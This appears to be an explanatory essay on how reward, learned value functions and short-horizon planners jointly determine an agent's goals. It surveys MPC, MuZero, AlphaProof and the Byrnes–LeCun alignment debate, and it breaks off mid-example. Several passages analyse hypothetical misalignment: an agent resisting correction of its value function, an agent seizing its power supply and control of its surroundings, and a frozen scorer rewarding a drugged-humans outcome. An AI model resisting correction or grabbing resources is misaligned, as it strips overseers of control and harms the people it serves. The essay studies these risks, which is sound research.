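# Where goals live in agents that pair short lookahead with learned value estimates

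## How these agents split a decision between lookahead and an estimate

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act from numerical scores on what it has done. Many such agents make decisions by simulating a few steps of the future in detail and using a single number from a trained network to estimate the value of everything after those steps. Examples include robot controllers, systems that search for solutions with a language model, and game-playing programs in the line of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go player. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the general practice decision-time planning, because the agent uses its model of the world at the moment of acting.

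Combining short lookahead with a learned estimate saves computation, because no robot can simulate the rest of its working day before each arm movement. If an agent could simulate everything, an inspector could learn its goal from the rule that scores it. But if an agent simulates only five steps and estimates the value of the rest, its goals may lie in both the scoring rule and the estimate, which might not agree.

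### The terms, on a drive home

*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a commuter who keeps revising her estimate of how long the drive home will take. Her *state* is everything about her situation that affects what happens next, including her location, the time and the rain. An *action* is a choice she can make, such as which exit to take. *Reward* is the number the agent is scored on at each step. For a driver who wants to get home soon, it is minus the minutes each leg takes. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *world model* is the rule, given or learned, that predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action.

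The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. The chapter sets γ to 1 for the drive because a minute counts the same at any point in the trip. Tasks without an end usually need a γ below 1 to keep the total reward finite. The *value function*, or critic, is a learned estimate of the total discounted reward still to come from a given state. In the drive, this is minus the number of minutes left. A value function is defined for a particular policy, because future rewards depend on how the agent will act. The optimal value function is the one for the best policy.

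Suppose the driver now plans, but can picture only one leg ahead. At a highway exit, she can turn onto a secondary road and reach her home street in ten minutes, or stay on the highway and reach the next exit in six. From experience, she estimates that the rest of the drive takes three minutes from her home street and twelve from the next exit. The totals are 13 and 18 minutes, so she turns off, even though the highway leg is shorter. If she had believed the next exit was five minutes from home, she would have stayed on the highway, with the same wish to be home and the same picture of the road.

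### The plan score

A *planner* is the procedure that generates candidate action sequences, scores them and picks one. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps it simulates before it stops and reads off the value function. The estimate placed on the state where the lookahead ends is the *tail value*. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018), by Lowrey, Rajeswaran and colleagues, writes the quantity that the planner maximises in its standard form, the *plan score*:

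r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V(s_H)

Here r_t is the reward at simulated step t, s_H is the last simulated state and V is the learned value function. The agent calculates the sum of γ^t r_t from t = 0 to H−1 by lookahead, but accepts V's estimate in the last term without checking it. Control engineers use costs instead of rewards, so they minimise the same expression with its signs reversed and call the last term the terminal cost.

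The agent carries out only the first action of the best-scoring sequence. It then observes its new state, discards the rest of the plan and plans again, with the horizon moved one step further on. Because the horizon keeps moving, the agent may never reach the state whose tail value decided the comparison. The tail value still influences every choice by biasing the agent towards states with higher estimated value.

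The split does not make decisions worse if the value function is perfect. The optimal value of a state equals the best available sum of the next reward and γ times the optimal value of the next state (the Bellman equation). Substituting this equation into itself H times gives the plan score, with the optimal value function as its tail. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) concludes that the optimal value function is the ideal terminal cost, since it holds exactly the information that the controller lacks beyond its last simulated step. The paper adds that the discounts inside the lookahead, on the tail and in the definition of the value function must be equal, or the agent solves a different problem from the one its designers posed.

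Suppose an agent receives the same reward r at every step forever. Its discounted total is r/(1−γ). An H-step lookahead accounts for a fraction 1−γ^H of that total, and the learned estimate covers the remaining γ^H. With γ at 0.99, the estimate covers 95% of the total when the lookahead is five steps and 61% when it is fifty. The planner would have to simulate 69 steps to account for half.

The γ^H share assumes constant reward. In a game that gives reward only at the last move, the tail is the whole score until the search reaches the end of the game, and in a task that gives reward early it is much less. The tail's share of the total also differs from its influence on the choice, because a planner compares plans and anything they have in common cancels out. If two plans end in equally valued states, the rewards inside the lookahead decide between them, even when γ^H is 0.95. γ^H measures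 how much of its future the agent has not checked, but which term decides a choice depends on how much the plans differ in each.

### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) is the oldest version, and the one engineers use. Bertsekas's *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea to control theory and operations research in the 1960s and 1970s and to early use in chemical plants. At each time step, the controller measures the state, an optimiser searches for the sequence of controls with the lowest cost over H steps plus a terminal cost, and the controller applies the first control in that sequence. Some optimisers follow gradients, while others, such as the cross-entropy method and MPPI (model predictive path integral control), sample many sequences and shift towards the better ones.

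*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) includes a system small enough to solve by hand that shows what the terminal cost does. The state x becomes ax + u at the next step, where u is the control and a is greater than 1, so without control the state moves away from zero. The controller looks one step ahead and minimises u²/2 for effort plus a penalty on the state's present distance from zero. No control can change the present distance, so the best choice is u = 0, and the state keeps growing. With an added terminal cost of s/2 times the square of the next state, the best control becomes −sax/(1+s), and the next state is ax/(1+s). If a = 2, the state still grows by a third at each step when s = 0.5, but halves when s = 3. Only s differs between these two cases, so it determines whether the state returns to zero.

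For a long time engineers designed terminal costs by hand. Jordana, Kleff and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control*, trained a neural network to provide the terminal cost and tested it on a KUKA industrial arm. The arm had to move back and forth between two points with a thin rod fixed between them. The controller looked ahead half a second, in ten steps of 50 milliseconds. It penalised distance from the target, joint speed and torque, and treated collision avoidance as a hard constraint. Without a terminal cost, the arm tried to pass under the rod and got stuck. With the learned one, it went over the top. Both controllers started their optimiser from the same initial guess and differed only in the terminal cost. The successful arm accumulated cost faster at first, because going over the rod takes more speed and torque, so half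 a second of lookahead alone would not have favoured that route.

Jordana and colleagues also turned the rod to angles outside the training data. The lookahead still enforced the collision constraints, but the value network no longer reliably guided the arm around the rod.

Other comparisons give similar results. In *GP–RL–MPC* (2026), replacing a terminal cost of zero with a learned one cut squared tracking error by 77% to 86% across five training runs, with the horizon, model, step costs and constraints held fixed. In *TACTIC* (2026), a robot arm in a maze task succeeded in six of ten trials with a learned tail value and two of ten without it. Ten trials is a small sample, and a terminal cost of zero is a weak baseline, so these results establish that a short-horizon controller needs some tail value, but not that a learned one beats a careful hand-made one. *TACTIC* also multiplies its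 learned value by 0.1 before adding it to the planner's cost. Such a factor sets the relative weight of the two terms, and unless it happens to put them in matching units, their sum no longer estimates any single return.

Designers differ in how much of the score they leave to learning. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) describes TD-MPC as learning the dynamics, the reward for intermediate steps and the value at the end, so every term in its plan score comes from a network. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, go further and drop the intermediate rewards. Their planner, RP1, rates a plan only by the critic's estimate for the final imagined state.

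### MuZero

AlphaZero searched with the rules of the game supplied. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built its successor MuZero to do without them. It has three connected networks:

- The representation function turns past observations, such as recent board positions or the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
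- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a value and a *policy prior*, a set of weights that suggests which actions to consider first.

Training requires only that MuZero's hidden state support good predictions of reward, value and policy. The hidden state doesn't have to match the real state of the game or hold enough information to redraw the screen. MuZero's world model is therefore not a goal-neutral description of the game, since the training signal for value helped to shape it.

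To choose a move, MuZero grows a tree of possible futures, one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the present state and walks down the tree, at each node taking the action with the highest

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average score of that action so far, P is its weight in the policy prior, N counts the visits to all actions at the node, n counts the visits to this one, and c is about 1.25 and grows slowly with N. An action with a large prior gets an early trial. As its visits mount up the bonus fades and Q takes over. When the walk leaves the known tree, the dynamics function computes one new state and the prediction function gives its value and prior. MuZero then passes the result back up the path. For every action on the way it adds the discounted predicted rewards between that action and the new leaf to the discounted value of the leaf, and averages the sum into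 Q. The sum has the form of the plan score, with H equal to the distance to the leaf.

Older tree searches often evaluated a leaf by playing the game out with quick moves, called a rollout. According to Bertsekas, the 1996 version of the backgammon program TD-Gammon still played on for a number of moves before applying its learned evaluation. MuZero replaces the rollout with a learned estimate of the leaf's value. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari, it picks a move at random, with probability proportional to how often the search visited that move from the top of the tree. It then starts a new search for the next decision.

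In board games, MuZero uses no discount and gets no reward before the end, so the backed-up sum reduces to the leaf value. When AlphaZero's search reached a finished game, it used the true result from its simulator, but MuZero uses the network's value even there. In Atari, the discount is 0.997 and each simulation adds a single node, so 50 simulations can look at most 50 steps ahead. Even at that depth, the leaf value would account for 86% of the total if reward were constant. The policy prior also affects the decision, because an action with a very small prior may get no visits, however good its consequences would have been.

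To train, MuZero encodes the first observation in a segment of recorded play, then runs the dynamics function forward five steps using the actions the agent took. At each step, the loss penalises differences between predicted and observed reward, between the policy prior and the search's visit counts, and between predicted value and a value target. Minimising this loss trains all three networks together. A search can go deeper than five steps, and how accurate the learned model remains at those depths is an empirical question.

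### Language models

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the state is the text so far. A language model generates several continuations of a mathematical solution, each a block of up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments). A separate value model with 1.5 billion parameters estimates the chance that each continuation will lead to a correct final answer. Lookahead stops at the end of the block, and the search keeps the blocks with the highest estimates and extends them. The value model is one kind of *verifier*, a model or program that scores a language model's partial or finished solutions.

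Provers that work in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, are closer to MuZero. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, whose network proposes tactics, or single proof steps, and estimates the return from each proof state. Lean executes the tactics, each tactic earns a reward of −1, and the lookahead stops at states that the search has not yet expanded. The critic in *NanoProof* (2026) similarly predicts the negative of the remaining proof depth. In *Aristotle* (2025), one language model does both the proposing and the scoring, with little more than a task marker in the prompt to indicate which task to do.

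### Where the estimates come from

No list of correct values is available to train the network, so it has to learn them from experience. The direct way is to wait for the outcome and then move the estimate towards it. In the textbook's driving example, the commuter leaves the highway expecting 15 more minutes but needs 23 because of a slow truck. Once home, she can move her estimate for that exit towards 23, for example halfway, to 19.

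*Bootstrapping* is the alternative. It fits each estimate to the observed reward plus a later estimate. Ten minutes after the exit the commuter is behind the truck and expects ten more, so her new evidence about the exit is 10 + 10 = 20 minutes. She can go halfway, to 17.5, while still on the road. In symbols, the learner replaces V(s) with

V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s′ is the next state and α is the size of the adjustment. Learning can start before the outcome is known, and even from fragments of experience that never reach one.

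The drawback is that the target contains an estimate, which may be wrong. Errors at later states then pass backward into earlier ones, as *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) points out. The commuter's figures show how these errors add up. Her estimate at the exit was 5 minutes short of what the next stage implied (15 against 20), her estimate behind the truck was 3 short (10 against 13), and her last one was right. The gaps sum to 8 minutes, which was her total error at the exit. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) derives the general result that, along a deterministic path with a known end value, the error in a value estimate equals the sum of all the later one-step gaps. This holds for any critic at any point in training.

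The training loss measures only the one-step gaps, so the error can be large even when the loss is small. Xu and colleagues show that if the gaps are random, average zero and are nearly independent, the typical error grows with the square root of the number of steps left. A typical gap of 0.1 then becomes an error of about 3 over 1,000 steps, but if the gaps all have the same sign, the error becomes 100. Gaps can share a sign because many algorithms build their target from the highest-valued next action, and the highest of several noisy estimates is more often too high than too low. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) traces this bias through the repeated updates. A discount below 1 limits the build-up to roughly the next 1/(1−γ) steps.

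Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested the effect on an artificial task, a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 positions in a row. At each position, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared a learner that bootstraps after every step with one that first adds up 64 observed rewards. Both had the same correct values to learn. As the lock grew longer, the one-step learner's performance fell faster, and it had large value errors.

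The usual remedy is to add up more observed rewards before using the estimate. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a range from one step, which relies most on bootstrapping, to infinitely many, which use none. But when the data come from someone else's behaviour, Xu and colleagues show that every poor action in the sum lowers the estimate, and that bias does not average out.

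MuZero trains its value estimates on final results in board games and, in Atari, on several observed rewards plus a value produced by a later search. Wang and colleagues train on final outcomes alone, so their value model doesn't inherit errors from earlier value estimates. But those outcomes come from solutions completed by one small language model, so even a perfectly trained value model would predict that model's chance of success. The *tail error*, the gap between the tail value and the best return obtainable from the state, would therefore not be zero.

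In several of these systems, the planner produces the training targets for the value estimate. Jordana and colleagues begin with no terminal cost, solve thousands of five-step problems and fit a network to the resulting costs. They then use that network as the terminal cost for the next round, and repeat this 500 times. If every fit were exact, each round would extend the network's estimate five steps further ahead. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* builds its targets in the same way, and proves that a given value error does less harm as the planner looks further ahead. The value function in such an agent is learned from earlier planning and keeps any errors introduced in earlier rounds.

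| System | Planner | World model | Reward inside the lookahead | Tail value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm under MPC | Gradient-based optimiser over ten control steps | Equations of motion | Minus the cost of distance, speed and torque | Minus the learned terminal cost |
| MuZero | Tree search guided by a policy prior | Learned dynamics function | Predicted reward; none in board games before the end | Learned value of the leaf |
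| Language model with a value model | Search over proposed blocks of text | None needed: the next state is the text plus the block | None before the final answer | Predicted chance of a correct answer |
| AlphaProof | Tree search over proposed tactics | Lean | −1 per tactic | Estimated return from the open proof state |

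## What it means to say that such an agent has a goal

The agents described so far choose actions by the plan score, which is the sum of simulated rewards and a tail value. Researchers have used the word "goal" for the rewards, the value function, their sum, the scores used in training, and the agent's conduct. Part of their disagreement about what such an agent's goal is comes from using the word differently.

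### Five things called the goal

- The *training reward* is the number that the environment or the designers' code gives the agent at each step while it learns. It shapes the networks, but the agent may have no access to it when it acts.
- The *reward model* supplies the rewards for simulated steps. In the robot arm it is a cost formula that engineers wrote. In MuZero it is a trained network, which can mispredict, and the RP1 planner does without one.
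- The *value function* supplies the tail value.
- The *plan score* is what the planner maximises.
- The *behavioural objective* is the goal that best explains what the agent does, whatever its designers trained it on.

An engineer can read the first four from the code or compute them. An observer has to infer the behavioural objective, and the result depends on which situations they have seen. In Jordana and colleagues' robot arm, the same cost formula served as both the training signal and the reward model, so the two could not differ. When the rod was at unfamiliar angles, the arm kept clear of it but did not reliably get around it. Someone who had watched only those runs might have concluded that the arm's whole objective was to avoid the rod, although the cost formula had not changed.

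What the designers wanted is a further matter, and none of the five has to match it.

### Is the value function a goal or a forecast?

In AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes's account, a planner compares possible futures and acts on the one with the best rating. In a complicated world, it has to use learned ratings because it cannot apply the real reward rule to those futures. The rule may depend on something like whether a person will be pleased with the result. Reward arrives only afterwards, when a learning routine raises or lowers the ratings of whatever seemed to lead to it. If a utility function is whatever ranks an agent's options, then on this account the agent's utility function is its current value function, meaning its learned ratings, and reward is an outside influence that changes those ratings from time to time.

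Byrnes also expects the value function to differ from the reward rule because they take different inputs. A reward rule might depend on a sensor or a button, while the value function rates states as the world model represents them. A world model can represent things that no sensor detects, such as the idea of rewriting the reward rule.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replied that a difference between reward and value is not a fault. Suppose an agent earns reward for being high up. At the top of a slide its reward is large, but the value of being there is low because it will soon be at the bottom. A value function that copied the reward would therefore be wrong. Demski treats the value function as a forecast, which is correct if it solves the Bellman equation for the given reward and world model.

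Byrnes accepted the correction and now compares value with the expected sum of rewards, but he still describes reward as an editor. Demski added that a forecast that is good on average may still not be good enough. He wants one that is never catastrophically wrong.

Byrnes and Demski disagree less than they seem to, because they use "value function" differently. Byrnes uses it for anything that rates a plan, and has said that he leaves open whether it rates states, actions or whole plans. Demski means V in the textbook sense. In an agent with a short lookahead, the plan score ranks the options, and V is one term of that score. The plan score can rank the agent's options today even if V is a poor forecast of reward, so both can be right about the same agent. Similarly, a commuter who wrongly believes that the next exit is five minutes from home stays on the highway because of that belief,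 but nobody would say that she wants to get home late.

The commuter and Byrnes's agent can differ in how they respond to an error. The commuter reaches the next exit, finds that she has twelve minutes to go and revises her estimate. Byrnes's agent may resist correction. If its world model can represent the learning routine, its value function can rate the routine's future edits as good or bad, and the planner will favour plans that prevent edits rated as bad. Byrnes therefore distinguishes the agent from the larger system that includes its learning routine. The larger system tends towards reward, while the agent pursues whatever it currently rates highly. In a frozen agent, the learning routine no longer changes the networks, and only the ratings remain.

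### A fixed cost beside a trained critic

In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an architecture that specifies the goal in a separate component. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes its six modules: perception, a world model, short-term memory, an actor that proposes action sequences, a configurator that prepares the other modules for the task, and a cost module. The cost module has two parts. The hard-wired *intrinsic cost* computes the agent's immediate discomfort, for example from damage or wasted energy, and the trainable critic predicts future intrinsic costs. The actor looks for the action sequence with the lowest estimated future cost and outputs its first action, as in model predictive control. With the signs reversed, the intrinsic cost is a reward rule and the critic is a value function.

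In LeCun's position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the agent's ultimate goal is to minimise intrinsic cost over the long run. Designers write this cost and training cannot change it, which is meant to stop the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour. The critic only predicts this cost. The design of the intrinsic cost therefore "determines the nature of the agent's behavior". LeCun's suggested ingredients include pain, hunger, curiosity, and pleasure in human company and in the joy of people nearby. Byrnes quotes the relevant passages in full in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

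The conclusion holds only if the cost is fixed, the critic predicts it correctly in situations the agent has never met, and the cost describes something its designers would want an agent to minimise. Byrnes doubts that the last two conditions hold.

Byrnes argues that an agent that dislikes hunger, in the form of a low battery, has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decline to recharge it. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons to gain control over its surroundings. LeCun could leave out all three, but Byrnes thinks curiosity may be essential for the agent to learn at all. He also thinks many useful aims, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentive.

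The parts of the intrinsic cost meant to make the agent friendly are harder to write down. The position paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses how engineers would build them. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are feeling joy or in pain. Engineers would then train a network on the scores, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. That network might give top marks to a scene of people strapped into beds on a permanent morphine and heroin drip, praising the robot for keeping it running. Byrnes does not claim that the agent would necessarily bring this about, but he guesses that some failure of this kind would be pretty likely, and he sees no strong reason to expect otherwise.

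On this reading, the frozen network must generalise from human labels to scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the critic must generalise from past costs to plans unlike any that the agent has tried. Making the intrinsic cost immutable doesn't help the critic generalise. Byrnes adds that planning tends to select for errors in both the network and the critic.

A reader pointed out that the intrinsic cost would probably receive the world model's internal variables instead of raw video. Byrnes answered that this creates another problem, because those variables change as the world model learns. A fixed cost formula can therefore start to penalise different things.

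Byrnes claims that nobody can yet write down an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to expect a highly capable agent to be controllable or to care about people. He calls this an open problem but thinks it probably has a solution, since human brains produce kindness by some mechanism.

Leventov (2023), in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, replied by proposing changes to the architecture. One is an "Altruism Controller", which keeps statistics on how much pro-social and self-serving costs contribute to the agent's plans in each kind of situation. Saving energy normally dominates the planning of an arm movement, but a plan for the whole day should depend mostly on whether people are happy at the end of it. If battery charge began to dominate a day's plan, the controller would make the agent replan at a higher level or reconfigure the actor. Leventov grants that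 the controller could fail, or that the robot could tamper with it.

The controller would help if selfish costs outweighed friendly ones. It would help little in the morphine case, where the friendly score itself drives the plan and the balance between the two kinds of cost would look acceptable.

Leventov also suggested adding components to the critic that judge whether a plan follows the disciplines of human ethics, epistemology, psychology and other fields. He conceded that people disagree about these disciplines and that he was unsure whether a network could learn them by imitation. Byrnes responded that even if one opinionated person's judgement settled every disagreement, he would still have no idea what code to write. Leventov then proposed a different design, which trains the actor on plans written by a language model and drops the cost module.

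Having the critic grade plans for their ethics, as suggested, would also change where the agent's goal is located. In LeCun's design, the critic only predicts a cost that is defined outside it. A critic that graded ethics would add standards of its own, so the intrinsic cost would no longer determine the agent's behaviour by itself.

### Why the split between reward and value is not unique

LeCun's argument depends on dividing the agent's score into a part that sets the goal and a part that forecasts the first part's future values. Once the agent stops learning, there are unlimited ways to divide the score without changing any of the agent's decisions.

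The mathematics comes from *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn. Done carelessly, it changes what the agent learns to do. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer player with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that is always safe. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a *potential*, and pay the agent

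γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from state s to state s′. If touching the ball raises the potential from 0 to 1, the agent gains γ by making contact and loses 1 at the next step by breaking it. That loss comes one step later, so it counts as γ, and the two cancel. Ng and colleagues proved that such a bonus never changes the optimal policy. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards by a positive factor and the like, any other change can make the agent's best policy worse in some environment.

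Their theorem concerns an agent that maximises total reward. An agent with a short lookahead also has a tail value, so the value function must change along with the reward. Replace

- r by r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and
- V by V − Φ.

The score of an H-step plan becomes

Σ γ^t [r_t + γΦ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)] + γ^H [V(s_H) − Φ(s_H)]

with t running from 0 to H−1. Consider the state s₁. It contributes +γΦ(s₁) through the step that arrives there and −γΦ(s₁) through the step that leaves, so it drops out. The same happens at every state between the start and the end. The sum *telescopes*, meaning that only its outer terms survive, and the bonuses add up to γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀). *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the same expression for a path of any finite length. The new tail contributes −γ^H Φ(s_H), which removes the term at the far end. What remains is

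new plan score = old plan score − Φ(s₀).

Every plan under comparison starts from the same state s₀, so every score shifts by the same amount and the best plan stays the best. This holds for any horizon and any potential, and also for planners that do not simply take the maximum. Adding a constant to every score does not affect the cross-entropy method, which ranks its sampled plans, or MPPI, which weights its plans by exponentials of their scores, normalized to sum to one.

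If we choose the value function itself as the potential, so that Φ = V, the new tail is V − V, which is zero everywhere, and the reward term contains the whole score. For example, suppose the commuter at the highway exit has the same estimates as before, her estimate for the exit where she now stands is 15 minutes, and γ is still 1.

| | Turn off | Stay on the highway |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward (minus the minutes of the leg) | −10 | −6 |
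| Original tail value | −3 | −12 |
| **Original plan score** | **−13** | **−18** |
| New reward | −10 − 3 + 15 = +2 | −6 − 12 + 15 = −3 |
| New tail value | 0 | 0 |
| **New plan score** | **+2** | **−3** |

Turning off comes out five minutes ahead in both versions. In the original, her reward is higher for the highway, but her tail value outweighs the difference. The new version has no tail value, and her reward alone makes turning off the better choice.

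Sun, Bagnell and Boots built a learner of this second kind in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (2018). They used an estimate of an expert's future costs, which in their experiments came from demonstrations, as the potential, and searched for policies that minimise the reshaped cost over k steps with no terminal cost added. They show by the same telescoping step that this equals the original cost over k steps plus γ^k times the estimate for the final state, minus the estimate for the first. If the estimate is perfect, a one-step lookahead is enough, because the reshaped reward already accounts for later consequences. The best action in each state scores zero, and any other action scores minus the extra cost it eventually causes.

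Reward and value have to change together. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that over a finite horizon the shaping bonuses alone leave the term γ^H Φ(s_H) in the total, which biases the agent towards end states with a high potential. Suppose the next exit were only six minutes from home. The commuter should stay on the highway, which takes 12 minutes, while turning off takes 13. If someone reshaped her reward with Φ = V without removing the old value estimate at the end of her lookahead, she would count the remaining drive twice. Staying would then come to 18 minutes and turning off to 16, so she would turn off.

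A designer can always move the tail into the reward, but can move all of the reward into the tail only if the reward already has the form of a potential difference or the agent's state includes a record of the rewards so far. Without such a record, the move is impossible if two actions lead from the same state to the same next state with different rewards, because any function of the final state gives both the same value. A planner such as RP1, which rates a plan only by its final imagined state, can therefore account for penalties along the way only if that state reflects them.

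### What this means for a frozen agent

In a frozen agent, neither the reward model nor the value function is the goal by itself. In the planner built by Sun and colleagues, the reward model mixes an expert's estimated future costs with the task's own costs. The reshaped commuter's value function contains only zeros, so someone who looked at nothing else might conclude that she cares about nothing beyond the next leg. Reading either part alone would give a wrong picture of the agent, even though its decisions can be predicted perfectly from the two together.

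Some quantities, including the ranking of plans and the tail error, stay the same under the change. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* states that reshaping lowers the true value of every state by Φ, for any policy and an unlimited horizon. The best obtainable return and the estimate both fall by Φ, so the gap between them does not change. Demski's standard also still applies, because if V solves the Bellman equation for the old reward, V − Φ solves it for the new one. A value function can therefore be checked for correctness only against a specified reward.

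With unlimited lookahead, the reshaped reward would also lead the agent to the same policies as the original. If γ is below 1 and V is bounded, the value estimate's contribution shrinks to zero as H grows, and in the limit the agent acts on reward alone. This gives LeCun's view some support, because the reward identifies, up to a choice of potential, what the agent would pursue if it could look ahead forever with an accurate model. But these agents look ahead only a few steps or a few dozen, and over that distance two agents with identical rewards and different value functions can behave differently.

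Reward and value differ in more than name. The result covers an agent whose functions are fixed and whose reward and value have been rewritten exactly. In a real agent, the two are acquired in different ways and respond differently when anything changes.

Training comes closest to preserving the equivalence. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a learner that receives the potential as shaping rewards with one that receives no bonus but has the potential added to its initial value estimates. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that this holds in the tabular case, where the agent stores a separate number for each state. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so networks trained to fit V and V − Φ will generally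 make different errors in states they have not seen. A hand-written cost formula may be the wrong formula, but it has no fitting errors.

The original and reshaped commuters behave identically until we edit them. If we delete the original commuter's tail value, she compares only the legs, six minutes against ten, and stays on the highway. Deleting the reshaped commuter's tail value doesn't change her choice, because it was already zero. If we instead replace the reward with fuel consumption, the original commuter still has her forecast of the minutes left and trades fuel against it, while the reshaped commuter no longer takes the rest of the drive home into account.

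Saying that an agent's goal "is in" its value function is a claim about how the agent was built and what would happen if someone changed that function. Researchers can confirm or refute the claim by intervening on the agent, but not by examining its plan scores.

### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

The ambiguity is much worse for an observer who cannot see inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the problem of inferring what people want from what they do. They define a planner as any rule that maps a reward function to a policy, so it includes all of a person's biases and mistakes. They then assume the observer knows exactly what the policy does in every state, and ask which pairs of planner and reward could have produced it.

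Any reward function could. For every policy and every reward there is a planner that connects them, if only the one that ignores its input and always returns that policy. Three degenerate pairs fit any behaviour whatever:

- an indifferent planner, which follows the policy regardless, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else;
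- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward's sign reversed.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and reward together. Given any pair that fits, a short piece of code recovers the policy by applying the planner to the reward, and another short piece turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. The sensible pair also has a mirror image that is about equally simple, in which the agent wants the exact opposite and plans to get as little of it as possible.

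The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen pair look simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account of a human being is more complicated than the degenerate ones, and they support this with qualitative arguments about the number and variety of human biases. The mirror image is a problem even without the conjecture, because someone trying to serve the inferred reward might be working directly against the real one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them.

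Access to separate modules largely answers this for the agents considered here. An engineer with the robot arm's code can see that its optimiser minimises the cost function, which settles the sign and rules out the mirror image. She can also substitute a different cost function and watch the movements change, which rules out the indifferent planner. Access therefore shows what the planner would do with other reward functions, which the observer in the proof cannot learn from its behaviour with only one.

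The division of the plan score into reward and value remains ambiguous, because the reshaped version is as legitimate a reading of the score as the original. If the value function is perfect and the agent looks one step ahead, the reshaped version comes close to the greedy pair, in which the reward marks the right action and the planner takes whichever action is marked. Preferring the engineers' own division is still an assumption, but the agent's training history supports it.

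A more practical doubt is whether the modules do what their names suggest. In the discussion under his post, Byrnes wrote that it matters that the world model and the value function are two data structures, and that engineers know where each is stored in memory, what role it plays and how training updates it. A reader objected that the labels are misleading, because an actor and a critic are each likely to develop a specialised model of the world, and the part called the world model can end up doing some of the planning and evaluation. Byrnes replied that even if someone renamed the value function "function #6241", he could still explain step by step how the algorithm would go wrong.

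His point about separate data structures holds best for designs like the robot arm, where engineers write out the equations of motion and the cost formula, and only the terminal cost is a network. It holds less well for MuZero, because the training signal for value helped shape its hidden state. In *Aristotle*, one language model both proposes proof steps and scores them, so an engineer cannot remove the scorer and examine it separately.

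The same reader pointed out two ordinary failures that the labels can hide. The critic may never closely approximate the value function it is supposed to represent, and the actor may learn to maximise something other than the critic's output. MuZero's policy prior shows how the second could happen, because the search may never visit an action with a very small prior. Even an engineer who could inspect every network and knew the plan score exactly would then have to check which plans the search had considered.

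## When a means to reward is treated as an end

A correct value function assigns a high number to any state from which the agent can go on to earn a lot of reward, even if the state itself earns nothing. Suppose a locked chest of gold is twenty steps away and its key is three steps away. Holding the key earns no reward but has a high value. If a planner simulates only five steps, none of its plans include opening the chest. It still fetches the key because plans that end with the key in hand have a higher tail value.

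The plan score includes this value once, at the last simulated state. If a designer instead adds the value of the current state to the reward at every step, the agent gets extra reward for each step it holds the key, and that extra reward stops when it opens the chest. The agent may get more total reward by never opening the chest, in which case holding the key has become an end rather than a means to the gold. Potential-based shaping avoids this because its bonuses cancel out along the way.

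### A three-state example

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this mistake the conflation of reward and value. They built an example in which a small amount of it produces the worst possible behaviour. It has three states:

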